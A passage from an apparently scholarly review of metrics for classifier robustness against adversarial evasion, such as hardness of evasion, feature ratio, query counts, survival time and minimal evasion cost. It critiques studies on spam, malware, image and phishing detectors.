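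Guo and colleagues hoped that the hypervolume would show small gains from weak defences, such as compressing an image before classification, that adversarial accuracy barely reflects. Their evidence for this is thin. Under the $L_2$ attack, both scores rank the three weak defences and the undefended network in the same order, with adversarial accuracy running from 2.50% to 20.21% and hypervolume from 0.0009 to 0.20. Under $L_\infty$ the orders differ, but no hypervolume exceeds 0.04. The undefended network's hypervolume under $L_2$ is also in doubt. It is 0.0009 in this comparison, but an undefended network with the same clean accuracy, 94.78%, scored 0.21 in their main comparison, and the first version of the paper doesn't explain the gap. Measured against 0.21, smoothing the image, the best of the three defences at 0.2033, would have brought no gain.

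## What does counting the changed features add?

When every feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a certain word appears in an email, each change has size 1 and the natural distance is the number of changes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, used this count to score a whole classifier. Their score, hardness of evasion, is the expected value, over malicious samples, of the minimum number of features an attacker must change to get past the classifier. For a word-based spam filter, it is the average number of words a spammer must add or disguise.

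The definition leaves out how difficult each change is. Biggio and colleagues think designers should choose features that are hard to disguise, but they also think the effort needed to change each feature is often very difficult to quantify. They therefore assume the attacker knows the features and can change any of them with some effort.

In the simplest case, all features have a weight of 1 and the classifier flags an input if at least $t$ of them are present. A malicious sample with $k\ge t$ features needs $k-t+1$ deletions to evade detection. An example in the paper has 300 independent features, each present in 25% of malicious samples and 15% of legitimate ones. With $t=60$, the classifier catches about 98% of malicious samples and wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate ones, and the hardness of evasion is 16. Lowering $t$ to 50 raises the hardness to 26, but the classifier then flags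 nearly a quarter of the legitimate samples. Hardness figures are therefore comparable only at similar false positive rates.

Biggio and colleagues used this example to compare the single classifier with a group of smaller ones that divide the features among them and flag an input if any member does. They report that the group is less accurate but harder to evade. Their formulas don't seem to support the second claim. With three members that each flag an input when at least 23 of their 100 features are present, the group also catches about 98% of malicious samples, but it wrongly flags 6.5% of legitimate ones and its hardness is only about 11.

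### Why evenly spread weights help

Most linear classifiers have unequal weights, so the attacker can evade them with the fewest changes by making the change that lowers the score most, then the next best, until the score drops below the threshold. If the possible reductions have a fixed total, the attacker needs the most changes when the weights are even, because the largest few reductions then add up to the least. This is why detector B in the earlier example needed six deletions and detector A only one.

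Kolcz and Teo proposed spam filters based on this principle, and *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) explains the reasoning. Training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and a spammer can guess many of those words. Limiting these weights forces the spammer to change more words, though it may reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and averages their weights. When a subset lacks the strongest words, the weaker ones get more weight.

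Evenness can be calculated without running an attack. Sort the absolute values of the $d$ weights from largest to smallest, and let $C_k$ be the share of the total held by the $k$ largest. Weight evenness is

$$E=\frac{2}{d-1}\Big(d-\sum_{k=1}^{d}C_k\Big),$$

which is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. Detector A scores 0.48 and detector B scores 1.

However, evenness ignores the threshold and the inputs. If detector B's threshold rises from 5 to 10, the malicious input, which scores 10.5, evades detection after one deletion, but $E$ is still 1. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest that evenness fails because it uses no information about the data. They don't say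 how much evenness varied among the classifiers, and low variation could explain the weak correlation. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use evenness as a substitute for attacking the classifier.

### Choosing features with an attacker in mind

Developers often keep only a subset of the available features, to save computing time or to improve accuracy when training data is scarce. If they choose the subset for accuracy alone, the resulting classifier may be easier to evade. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the subset $\theta$ of a given size that maximises

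$$G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the estimated accuracy, $S$ is the hardness of evasion and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries adding each remaining feature in turn, trains and attacks the resulting classifier, and keeps the feature that gives the highest total. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. Both are slow because every candidate needs its own training and its own simulated attacks.

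They tested the method on two tasks:

| | Spam | Malicious PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Data available | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails | 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files |
| Features | 500 words, present or absent | Counts of 114 keywords |
| Classifier | Linear support vector machine | Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel |
| Search | Forward selection, $\lambda=0.5$ | Backward elimination, $\lambda=0.9$ |
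| Attacker's options | Add or disguise up to 20 words | Add up to 50 keywords, remove none |
| Repetitions | 5, each with 2,500 training and 2,500 test emails | 10, each with 500 training and 500 test files |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method and ordinary selection caught similar shares of unaltered spam. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more at all four subset sizes tested, from 100 to 400 words, whether the attacker knew the filter or had to practise on a substitute trained on 500 emails. But if allowed to alter 20 words, even an attacker with only the substitute could evade the filter almost every time, provided they knew which words it used.

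The PDF results were weaker. They varied a good deal between repetitions, and few differences were significant when the attacker knew the classifier. When the attacker had a substitute classifier instead, the new method was significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 keywords, but only if the attacker could add more than three keywords.

Zhang and colleagues use the $L_1$ distance for $S$. With yes-or-no features, this equals the number of features changed. In the PDF test, it equals the number of keywords added, divided by 100, so adding the same keyword 50 times counts as 50 additions even though it changes only one of the 114 features.

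### The number of changes and their size

The feature ratio is the share of features that the attacker changed. Lee, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attack-Based Robustness Evaluation for Trustworthy AI*, include it in their composite score, SARS, and illustrate the reason with an image of 1,024 pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker adds 10 to every pixel and another adds 128 to each of 80 pixels. Lee and colleagues call these equal amounts of perturbation, but they are equal only in $L_1$:

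| | 10 added to all 1,024 pixels | 128 added to each of 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ratio | 100% | 7.8% |
| $L_1$ | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| $L_2$ | 320 | 1,145 |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 | 128 |

The first attacker changes almost 13 times as many pixels, while the second produces an $L_2$ distance 3.6 times as large. The $L_2$ distance also doesn't determine the feature ratio. If the second attacker added about 36 to each of the 80 pixels, the two $L_2$ distances would be equal, but the ratio would still be 7.8%. As Lee and colleagues point out, a small change to every pixel is hard to see, whereas a large change to a few is easy to spot. For images, the attack with the lower feature ratio may therefore be easier to notice.

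### When a high feature ratio indicates robustness

Lee and colleagues argue that a sample whose label changes only when 90% of its features change is harder to attack than one that needs a single change. This holds only if the attack minimized the number of changes, which attacks limited by $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ don't need to do. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, changing one more feature doesn't increase the perturbation's size as long as the change is no bigger than the largest already made. Under $L_2$, the smallest change that fools a linear classifier alters each feature in proportion to its weight. Against detector A, this change lowers the heavy feature by 0.86 and each of the other nine by 0.07. The feature ratio is therefore 100%, although deleting one feature would have been enough. Lee and colleagues' experiment used PGD with an $L_2$ limit, and they don't report the feature ratios.

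On tabular data, the ratio varies widely with the attack. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four types of model and eleven datasets. On the eight datasets with only numerical features, the three $L_\infty$ attacks (PGD, the fast gradient sign method and a related iterative method) changed roughly 80 to 100% of the features in most cases. DeepFool typically changed between 17 and 80%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack between 0 and 74%.

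He and colleagues interpret the low ratios for the Carlini and Wagner attack as a sign that it picks out the most influential features. That can't explain the ratios of zero on two of the datasets, where the attack changed no features of the inputs to a logistic regression and so left the model's answers unchanged. Those zeros mean that the attack failed, whereas a low ratio from a successful attack means that the classifier is fragile. Averaging the ratio over successful attacks only, and reporting the success rate alongside it, distinguishes these cases.

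Some attacks do try to minimise the count. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, start from the difficulty that a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They replace it with the smooth sum

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma=0.001$. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Used alone, this sum led the attack to change every feature, most of them only slightly. The full attack therefore resets changes below a cut-off to zero at each step. It raises the cut-off while the image is misclassified and lowers it when the classifier gets the image right again. Anyone who reports a feature ratio from another attack should likewise say how large a change must be to count.

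Cinà and colleagues compared their attack with others on CIFAR-10 images, each of which has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The table gives the median number of values changed for four defended networks. C1 and C2 were trained to resist $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, and C3 and C4 were trained to resist $L_1$ attacks.

| Attack | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 15 | 32 | 20 |
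| Brendel and Bethge, started from a misclassified image | 16 | 17 | 34 | 22 |
| Fast Minimum Norm | 26 | 33 | 52 | 34 |
| Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent | 63 | 55 | 75 | 66 |
| Elastic-Net | 90 | 360 | 800 | 768 |
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 3,070 | 3,072 | 69 |

For C1, the feature ratio ranges from 0.36% to 100% depending on the attack. SparseFool succeeded on only 56% of the images, but even among the other five attacks, which always succeeded, the medians differ by a factor of eight. The choice of attack also affects the ranking. C1 needs the fewest changes under σ-zero, C2 under Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent and C4 under SparseFool. Every figure is an upper bound on the true median, so the lowest in each column is the most informative. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, and C1's lowest median, 11, may still be too high.

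The optimiser can affect how many features an attack changes, even when the norms are almost the same. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an attack that uses the $L_1$ norm with one that uses the $L_{1.01}$ norm. The $L_1$ attack changed more features on most models, although it had looked sparser by a less strict measure. Both attacks generally changed more features after adversarial training. The paper interprets this as greater robustness to sparse changes, which is plausible, but an attack that minimises the number of changed features would be a better test.

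### What counts as one feature?

Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so an attack that changes 11 values may alter anywhere from 4 to 11 pixels, or 0.4 to 1.1% of a 1,024-pixel image. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks designed to change few values do better than attacks designed to change few pixels when values are counted, but worse when pixels are counted. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count values or pixels before choosing the attack.

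Categories raise a similar problem because preprocessing often turns a category such as marital status into one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). Changing the category then changes two columns. In Adult, one of the datasets that He and colleagues used, 6 numerical features and 8 categories become 105 columns. Changing one category changes 7.1% of the 14 original features but only 1.9% of the columns. Even if an attacker changed all 14 features, a valid record would differ in at most 22 columns (21%). PGD changed about half of the 99 category columns, whereas a valid record can differ in at most 16. Counting each category once, in both the numerator and the denominator, avoids this distortion.

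Other features change together because one action affects them all. Padding a network packet can change the total number of bytes, the average packet length and the maximum packet length. Counting these as three changes makes the attack look more laborious than it is. If the score is meant to measure effort, it should divide the number of separate actions the attacker takes by the number available.

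Counting features that the attacker can't change lowers the share of features changed. Suppose an attacker controls 4 of a detector's 20 features and must change all 4 to evade it. The attack changes 20% of all features but 100% of the changeable ones. If the developer adds 20 features that the attacker can't change and the classifier ignores, the first figure drops to 10%, although evasion is no easier. Dividing by only the changeable features avoids this problem but hides how many changes the attacker must make. A detector with one changeable feature, which the attacker must change, also has a ratio of 100%, although evading it takes one change instead of four.

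The feature ratio is a poor guide when classifiers have different numbers of features, which is where Lee and colleagues hope it will help. If a spammer must alter 10 of the 100 words that one filter checks and 20 of the 500 that another checks, the ratios are 10% and 4%. The second filter has the lower ratio but makes the spammer alter twice as many words.

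## How much searching does a successful attack take?

Suppose detector C has 100 yes-or-no features and lets a malicious input through only if two particular features change and the other 98 stay as they are. C is easy to evade if measured by the number of changes, but an attacker who knows nothing about C and tries the 4,950 possible pairs of features in random order needs about 2,475 attempts on average. Detector D lets the input through once any six features have changed, so an attacker who changes one feature after another succeeds on the sixth attempt. Evading D takes three times as many changes as evading C but only about one four-hundredth as many attempts.

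Some evaluators nevertheless use one term for both the size of a change and the work of finding it. *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for the HEART library, which tests image classifiers and object detectors, gives perturbation size and number of queries as two examples of "attack effort". An evaluator can plot accuracy against either, but the two plots can rank classifiers in opposite orders, as C and D show.

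### Queries, time and throughput

A query is one submission of an input to the classifier. *Queries to first success* is the number of submissions up to and including the first one that evades detection. Because every test has to stop at some point, evaluators also report *success within a query limit*, the share of inputs that evade detection within a set number of queries. *Computing time* includes the work the attacker's own machine does between queries. *Throughput* is the number of successful samples per unit of time, counting the time spent on failed attempts. For example, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* cites a comparison of five programs that alter malware, the most efficient of which took 5.73 seconds per sample. That is about 628 samples an hour, but if only a tenth of them got past a given detector, the throughput would be about 63 an hour.

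The average number of queries is easy to misread because it usually covers only successful attacks. Suppose that detectors E and F each face ten malicious files, with a limit of 1,000 queries per file. One file gets past E after 5 queries, and the other nine never do. Four files get past F after 20 queries each, and the other six after 70 each. The average is then 5 queries for E and 50 for F, even though E stopped nine files and F stopped none.

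| Measure | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Success within 10 queries | 10% | 0% |
| Success within 50 queries | 10% | 40% |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 10% | 100% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 5 | 50 |
| Median queries, all files | over 1,000 | 70 |
| All queries divided by successes | 9,005 | 50 |

The mean number of queries over successes makes F look ten times as hard to evade as E, although every file gets past F and only one in ten gets past E. This mean leaves out the 9,000 queries the attacker made on the nine files that E stopped. Dividing all queries by the number of successes includes them, but the result then depends on the query limit. Raising the limit to 10,000 queries per file would raise E's figure from 9,005 to 90,005 and leave F's at 50.

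E is harder than F only for some attackers, though. An attacker with a large supply of interchangeable files can abandon each one after 5 queries. About one in ten will get through, so each success takes about 50 queries, the same as against F. An attacker who needs one particular file to get through will probably fail against E however long they try. A plot of success rate against the query limit covers both cases, which no single average can do.

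### Malware detectors before and after hardening

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports average query counts for three malware families. For each family, the researchers used 500 files, half of them malicious, and trained a random forest. An automated attack then altered malicious test files and queried the detector. They repeated the test on a detector retrained once on adversarial samples, and on one hardened in rounds. In each round, they attacked the latest detector and added the samples that evaded it to its training data.

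| Family | Original detector | Retrained once | Hardened in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% evade, 15.93 queries | 6.25%, 932.33 queries | 0%, no average |
| Strab | 77.36%, 31.17 queries | 45.28%, 79.71 queries | 1.89%, 3,118 queries |
| DCRat | 96.00%, 16.44 queries | 90.00%, 60.13 queries | 0%, no average |

The query counts are most useful for DCRat, where one round of retraining lowered the evasion rate by only six percentage points but raised the average number of queries by a factor of 3.7. The paper calls the retraining ineffective, and its text describes the change in evasion rate as a slight increase, which contradicts its own table. The extra queries might matter to an attacker limited to 20 or 30 per file, though they would hardly affect one with unlimited queries.

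The large numbers in the table appear to come from very few files. All the published percentages and averages fit test sets of 48 Mokes, 53 Strab and 50 DCRat files, with averages taken over successful attacks only. If the averages were calculated this way, 932.33 is a mean over three files, and 3,118 is the count for a single Strab file. The paper's claim that hardening raised the number of queries per successful evasion by up to two orders of magnitude, from 31 to 3,118, would then depend on that one file. The average would leave out the 52 Strab files on which the attack failed, however many queries it made.

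The two detectors that stopped every attack have no average query count, so the best results in the table can't be compared on that measure. Stopping every attack on so few files also doesn't prove that a detector is immune. If 6% of all Mokes files could evade the hardened detector, a test of 48 files would still show no evasions about one time in twenty.

An attack can find few new adversarial samples in one hardening round and many in the next. For Strab, the attack produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new samples in successive rounds, so anyone who stopped after the third might have wrongly concluded that the attack was nearly exhausted.

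### Adversarial sparsity

A query count measures how much searching one attack did. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, try to measure how common successful perturbations are around an input. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every input. A strong attack still finds one of the remaining 1%, so adversarial accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence. The defence might still help against an attacker who can make only some kinds of change.

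Sampling perturbations at random and counting the successes doesn't work for images, because successes are far too rare. Olivier and Raj restrict the direction of the perturbation instead. For an $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$, they consider only perturbations that use the whole budget, pick a random direction $u$, and ask how far the attack must be free to turn away from $u$ before it can succeed. Adversarial sparsity is the average of this angle over all directions:

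$$\text{AS}(f,x,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\inf\big\{\angle(u,\delta):\ \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big\}\Big].$$

A larger angle means successful perturbations are harder to find. For $L_\infty$, every feature changes by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The procedure starts from a random set of signs, then lets the attack choose the sign of one more feature at a time, in random order. The score is the number of signs the attack must be able to choose in order to succeed.

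To estimate the angle for one direction, Olivier and Raj start with the range from 0 to $\pi$ radians and run PGD with the perturbation confined to within $\pi/2$ of $u$. If PGD succeeds, they repeat the test on the lower half of the range; otherwise, they use the upper half. After ten steps, they know the angle to within about 0.003 radians. With 100 directions and 20 PGD iterations per run, a single image takes 20,000 gradient steps, or a few seconds on one graphics card. Since PGD can miss adversarial perturbations that exist, the estimate tends to be too high.

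They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. An undefended network had a sparsity of 0.180 radians, about 10 degrees. Two large networks with the same architecture, both adversarially trained, had almost the same adversarial accuracy but different sparsities:

| | Trained with extra data | Trained without extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.74% | 92.41% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 80.5% | 80.4% |
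| Attack success rate (calculated) | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial sparsity | 0.590 | 0.545 |

The attack needs 2.6 degrees more freedom against the network with extra data. This gap is much larger than the error from sampling directions, which is about 0.004 per image. (Olivier and Raj give 0.002, but their standard deviation of up to 0.022 over 100 directions implies the larger figure.) However, sparsity, like adversarial severity, is averaged only over the images on which an attack can succeed, and these images differ between the networks. The network with extra data has the higher attack success rate, and the additional images on which attacks succeed may have few successful perturbations, which would raise its average.

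The same selection effect appears under $L_\infty$, where networks with higher adversarial accuracy often have lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with few successful perturbations. Those images then drop out of the average, which is left with the ones that are harder to protect. They mention giving fully protected images the maximum score instead. However, with most images at the maximum, the average would largely repeat adversarial accuracy.

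Sparsity is more informative when every classifier has zero adversarial accuracy. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification left adversarial accuracy at 0% but raised $L_\infty$ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9 features. Smoothing the images raised it to 77.7. Neither defence raised sparsity under $L_2$. JPEG compression therefore seems to remove some $L_\infty$ perturbations, not just hide them from a weak attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

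It is less clear how much sparsity adds to the minimal perturbation. If the boundary between two labels is flat near an image, sparsity adds nothing. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary. If that route has length $\rho$, the sparsity is then about $\arcsin(\rho/\epsilon)$. The angle would vary between directions with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$, which fits the values below 0.022 that Olivier and Raj measured. On this assumption, sparsities of 0.545 and 0.590 correspond to distances of about 0.26 and 0.28. Real boundaries are curved, so sparsity may add something, but we can't tell how much from a comparison with adversarial accuracy alone.

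Sparsity can also rank classifiers badly when successful perturbations are concentrated in one region. In an example from Olivier and Raj, a network fails whenever one particular pixel value goes up, so half of all $L_\infty$ perturbations succeed. Half of the random starting points then score 0. The others score the position of that pixel value in the random order, which averages about 1,536. The overall score is about 768, nearly three times the 277 scored by the best defended network in their experiments. Yet an attacker who raised or lowered each pixel value at random would need only two attempts on average to fool this network.

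### Attack time and training time

Meyers (2025) claims in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, that attackers can often generate adversarial samples in linear time, which gives them an advantage over developers, whose training time grows faster.

The claim comes from experiments with support vector machines in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2024). The computation needed to train such a model grows at least with the square of the number of training samples, while the computation needed for a PGD attack grows in proportion to the number of samples attacked and the number of steps. Adversarial training that doubles the size of the training set therefore roughly quadruples the computation needed for training.

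Linear time describes how an attack's running time grows, not whether the attack works. PGD with a fixed number of steps takes linear time even against a classifier it never fools. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth also assumed a strong attacker, who knew the model's gradients and could shift every feature by up to one standard deviation. In their tests, attack time was uncorrelated with success, which depended more on the size of the perturbation and of each step. Running time is therefore a measure of robustness only when combined with the number of successes.

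The quadratic growth in training computation is also specific to support vector machines. For neural networks, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, assume that training computation is proportional to the number of training samples. They borrow their argument for the attacker's advantage from cryptography, where an algorithm counts as broken if an attack on it takes a relatively small amount of time. This argument doesn't rely on growth rates.

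The thesis defines a basic measure for this purpose:

$$\text{time to failure}=\frac{\text{total attack time}}{\text{number of failures}}.$$

If a 60-second attack produces 20 misclassified samples, the time to failure is 3 seconds. The calculation is the same as in the last row of the table for E and F, with seconds in place of queries. By the thesis's definition, a failure is any wrong prediction on the attacked data, including on inputs the classifier already got wrong. An inaccurate classifier can therefore have a short time to failure even if the attack achieves nothing.

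To predict how long a classifier will hold out, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues use survival analysis, a method that doctors use to study how long patients live after treatment. The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that no misclassification has occurred by time $t$, and the expected survival time is the area under it:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\int_0^{t^*}S(t)\,dt,$$

where $t^*$ is the latest time observed, whether or not the attack had succeeded by then. Inputs that outlast the test thus count for the whole of it. Applied to queries, with a limit of 1,000, this gives 900.5 for detector E and 50 for detector F, which is a far better description of the two than means of 5 and 50. The fitted model can also include a network's depth, its number of training epochs or the attack's budget, to estimate how each affects survival.

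The training rate and survival heuristic, or TRASH, is the ratio of training time to survival time. If the developer and attacker use similar hardware, the price per second cancels out. A network that takes 1,000 seconds to train on 50,000 images takes 0.02 seconds per image. If an attack produces a misclassification every 0.005 seconds, finding a failure takes less time than training on one image, and Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues would call the network broken. The comparison understates the attacker's advantage, because the developer can't repair a network by training on one image.

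TRASH is meant for rejecting weak designs early, and the experiments found many. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues conclude that ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, is "hopelessly insecure" even against simple white-box attacks. In later work for the thesis, models that cost several dollars to train could be compromised for pennies. This suggests that retraining after every successful attack is a losing strategy, though the initial training can still be a good investment because a developer does it once and may use the classifier for millions of inputs.

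Their experiments also showed that survival time has a weakness as a score, because it favors slow classifiers. Deeper networks survived slightly longer than shallow ones, mainly because they take longer to classify an image and less because they are more robust. If a developer added a one-second pause to every answer, a successful attack that takes 50 queries would take 50 seconds longer, although adversarial samples would be no harder to find. An attacker with their own copy of the model would remove the pause.

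### Would queries or operation counts be fairer than seconds?

Lee and colleagues left computing time out of SARS because it varies with the experimental environment. (AURORA, another composite score, does use attack time.) They are right about times measured in different laboratories, since a faster graphics card or better code shortens an attack. Running attacks in parallel also shortens the elapsed time without reducing the total computation. A ratio such as TRASH removes some of this variation, but only if a change of hardware speeds up training and attack equally.

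The number of queries doesn't depend on hardware, and it matters in practice because the operator of an online classifier can block a user who sends too many. Query counts work well for comparing black-box attacks that receive the same kind of answer. An attack that receives the classifier's score gets more information from each query than one that receives only the label, so their query counts aren't comparable. Query counts also leave out offline searching, since a white-box attacker may search for hours on a private copy of the classifier and send the operator a single query.

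Some attackers also make most of their queries before they attack anything. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth cite earlier work in which an attacker reconstructs a model with $p+1$ unknown parameters from $p+1$ queries, provided that the model returns its confidence. For a linear spam filter with 500 words, that is 501 queries. The attacker can then work out every evasion without querying the filter again. Over 1,000 emails, this averages about 1.5 queries per email, including one to deliver it. In a test that attacked only one email, the figure would be 502.

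Counting the operations an attack performs, such as additions and multiplications, would cover this private work and wouldn't depend on the speed of the machine. For attacks on a single network, an evaluator can simply count forward and backward passes and allow every attack the same number. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that uneven computational budgets can bias robustness tests. Counts are harder to compare across kinds of classifier, because a decision tree mostly compares numbers while a neural network mostly multiplies them, and equal counts may not take equal time or money.

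Operation counts also can't replace query counts, because computation and queries are limited for different reasons. An attacker can rent more computing power, but can't get more attempts on a system that locks them out after the tenth. An evaluator who wants to cover both has to report two numbers, each with its limit and with failed attacks included. Neither number includes the cost of making the changes, such as registering a new domain for a phishing page.

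## What would the changes cost a real attacker?

Suppose a phishing detector scores where a web page's links lead and how old its domain is, each as −1 (suspicious), 0 (unclear) or +1 (legitimate). Moving either score from −1 to +1 changes one feature by 2, so the feature ratio and all four distances are the same for both changes. But an attacker can rewrite the links in an afternoon, while getting the higher score for a new domain means waiting months for it to age.

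Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022), who also study phishing websites, complain that evasion researchers give little thought to what an attack costs. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assign a cost to every change and calculate the lowest-cost way to evade each detector.

### The price list

They sort the features into three groups according to how long a change takes:

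| Feature group | Half step (−1 to 0, or 0 to +1) | Full step (−1 to +1) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: links, forms, certificate, form of the web address | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| Semi-domain: length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure: domain age, DNS record, traffic, page rank | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

This is the base schedule. A second, strict schedule is the same except that attackers can't raise an infrastructure feature to +1, on the grounds that a short campaign leaves no time for it. Allagan and colleagues cite measurements in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% were over within 72 hours.

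The units measure difficulty, not money, and they aren't proportional to time. A change that one person can make within a day is rated 1, and a change that needs several weeks is rated 4. Allagan and colleagues say their conclusions depend more on the order of the ratings than on their size.

Attackers may only raise a feature's value, which means removing suspicious signs. They may not add harmless-looking content, exploit bugs in the feature extractor, or make a feature look worse even when a quirk of the classifier means this would help them evade it. At the same prices, a less restricted attacker would pay the same or less, because having more options cannot raise the cost of the cheapest one.

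### Finding the cheapest route

The price of turning a page $x$ into $x'$, written $C(x\to x')$, is the sum of the prices of the individual edits. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest such price that gets a detected page past the classifier $f$:

$$\text{MEC}(x)=\min\{C(x\to x'):\ f(x')=\text{legitimate}\}.$$

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring robustness by the minimal adversarial cost, which is the cost of the cheapest sequence of permitted changes that evades the classifier. If every change cost 1, the average minimal adversarial cost would be the hardness of evasion.

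Allagan and colleagues calculate the MEC with uniform-cost search, which examines altered versions of the page in order of price. For a small example, take a detector with three features: links and certificate, which are surface features, and domain age. It calculates

$$2\times\text{links}+\text{certificate}+3\times\text{age}+1$$

and labels the page legitimate if the result is at least 0. A phishing page with −1 for all three features scores −5. The search puts this page in a queue at a price of 0, then repeatedly takes out the cheapest version and checks its label. If the label is still phishing, the search adds every version that one more edit can produce.

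| Price | Versions examined (links, certificate, age) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1) | −5 |
| 1 | (0, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, −1) | −3 and −4 |
| 2 | (+1, −1, −1), (0, 0, −1) and (−1, +1, −1) | −1, −2 and −3 |
| 3 | (+1, 0, −1) | 0, legitimate |

The MEC is 3. The attacker fixes the links completely, at a cost of 2, and improves the certificate by half a step. Raising domain age alone from −1 to +1 would also work, since (−1, −1, +1) scores 1. This version enters the queue at the first step, but it costs 8, so the search stops before checking it. Everything left in the queue at that point costs at least 3, and further edits only add to the cost, so no cheaper evasion exists.

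Uniform-cost search can become very slow when there are many possible changes. Kulynych and colleagues therefore use A\* search, which adds an estimate of the remaining cost to each version's cost so far. It still finds the cheapest evasion as long as the estimate is never too high. Allagan and colleagues didn't need A\* search. They stopped each search at a cost of 18, recorded an infinite MEC if it had found no evasion by then, and needed a median of 0.3 seconds per page with all 30 features.

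### From single pages to a score

The evasion survival rate is the share of detected phishing pages that an attacker with a budget of $B$ cannot get past the classifier:

$$S(B)=\Pr\big[\text{MEC}(x)>B\big].$$

The feature robustness index (FRI) is the area under this curve, divided by the largest budget considered:

$$\text{FRI}=\frac{1}{B_{\max}}\int_0^{B_{\max}}S(B)\,dB,\qquad B_{\max}=18.$$

With whole-number prices, a page survives every budget below its MEC, so the area equals the mean MEC, counting any MEC above 18 as 18. If four pages have MECs of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the FRI is $2/18\approx0.11$.

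The choice of $B_{\max}$ changes the score. With $B_{\max}=18$, XGBoost, one of the classifiers in the study, has an FRI of 0.092, which corresponds to an area of $0.092\times18\approx1.66$. Hardly any pages survive a budget of more than 4, so the area up to 9 is almost the same. Setting $B_{\max}=9$ would therefore roughly double the same classifier's FRI, to about 0.184.

If some pages never evade the classifier, even comparisons at a shared $B_{\max}$ depend on its value. With a smaller feature set and the strict schedule, XGBoost has an FRI of 0.251, and 19% of pages have no evasion within 18 units. If all the other pages can evade it within 9 units, cutting $B_{\max}$ to 9 raises this FRI only to about 0.31, and the advantage over the first version shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to 1.7. Reporting the mean MEC of the evadable pages alongside the share of pages with no evasion within the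 tested budget would avoid this problem.

The printed FRI values also don't match the method described. Allagan and colleagues say they add up $S(B)$ at the left end of each unit, which includes $S(0)=1$, so no FRI can be below $1/18\approx0.056$, but they print values from 0.042 to 0.049 for one feature set. Averaging the two ends of each unit instead would lower a typical value by 0.028 and could explain the discrepancy, but they don't mention doing so. Comparisons between the classifiers should still hold, since the error would be nearly the same for all of them.

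The robustness concentration index describes where the edits fall. Let $N_j$ be the number of edits to feature $j$ over all the cheapest evasions found. Then

$$\text{RCI}_k=\frac{\text{sum of the }k\text{ largest }N_j}{\text{sum of all }N_j}.$$

An $\text{RCI}_3$ of 0.9 means that 90% of edits changed the same three features. If edits were spread evenly across all features, $\text{RCI}_3$ would be 0.10 with 30 features and 0.375 with eight, so the index isn't comparable between feature sets of different sizes. Two evasions of a page can take the same effort but change different features. Allagan and colleagues broke such ties in ten random orders and found that $\text{RCI}_3$ hardly changed.

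### Four classifiers with a median cost of 2

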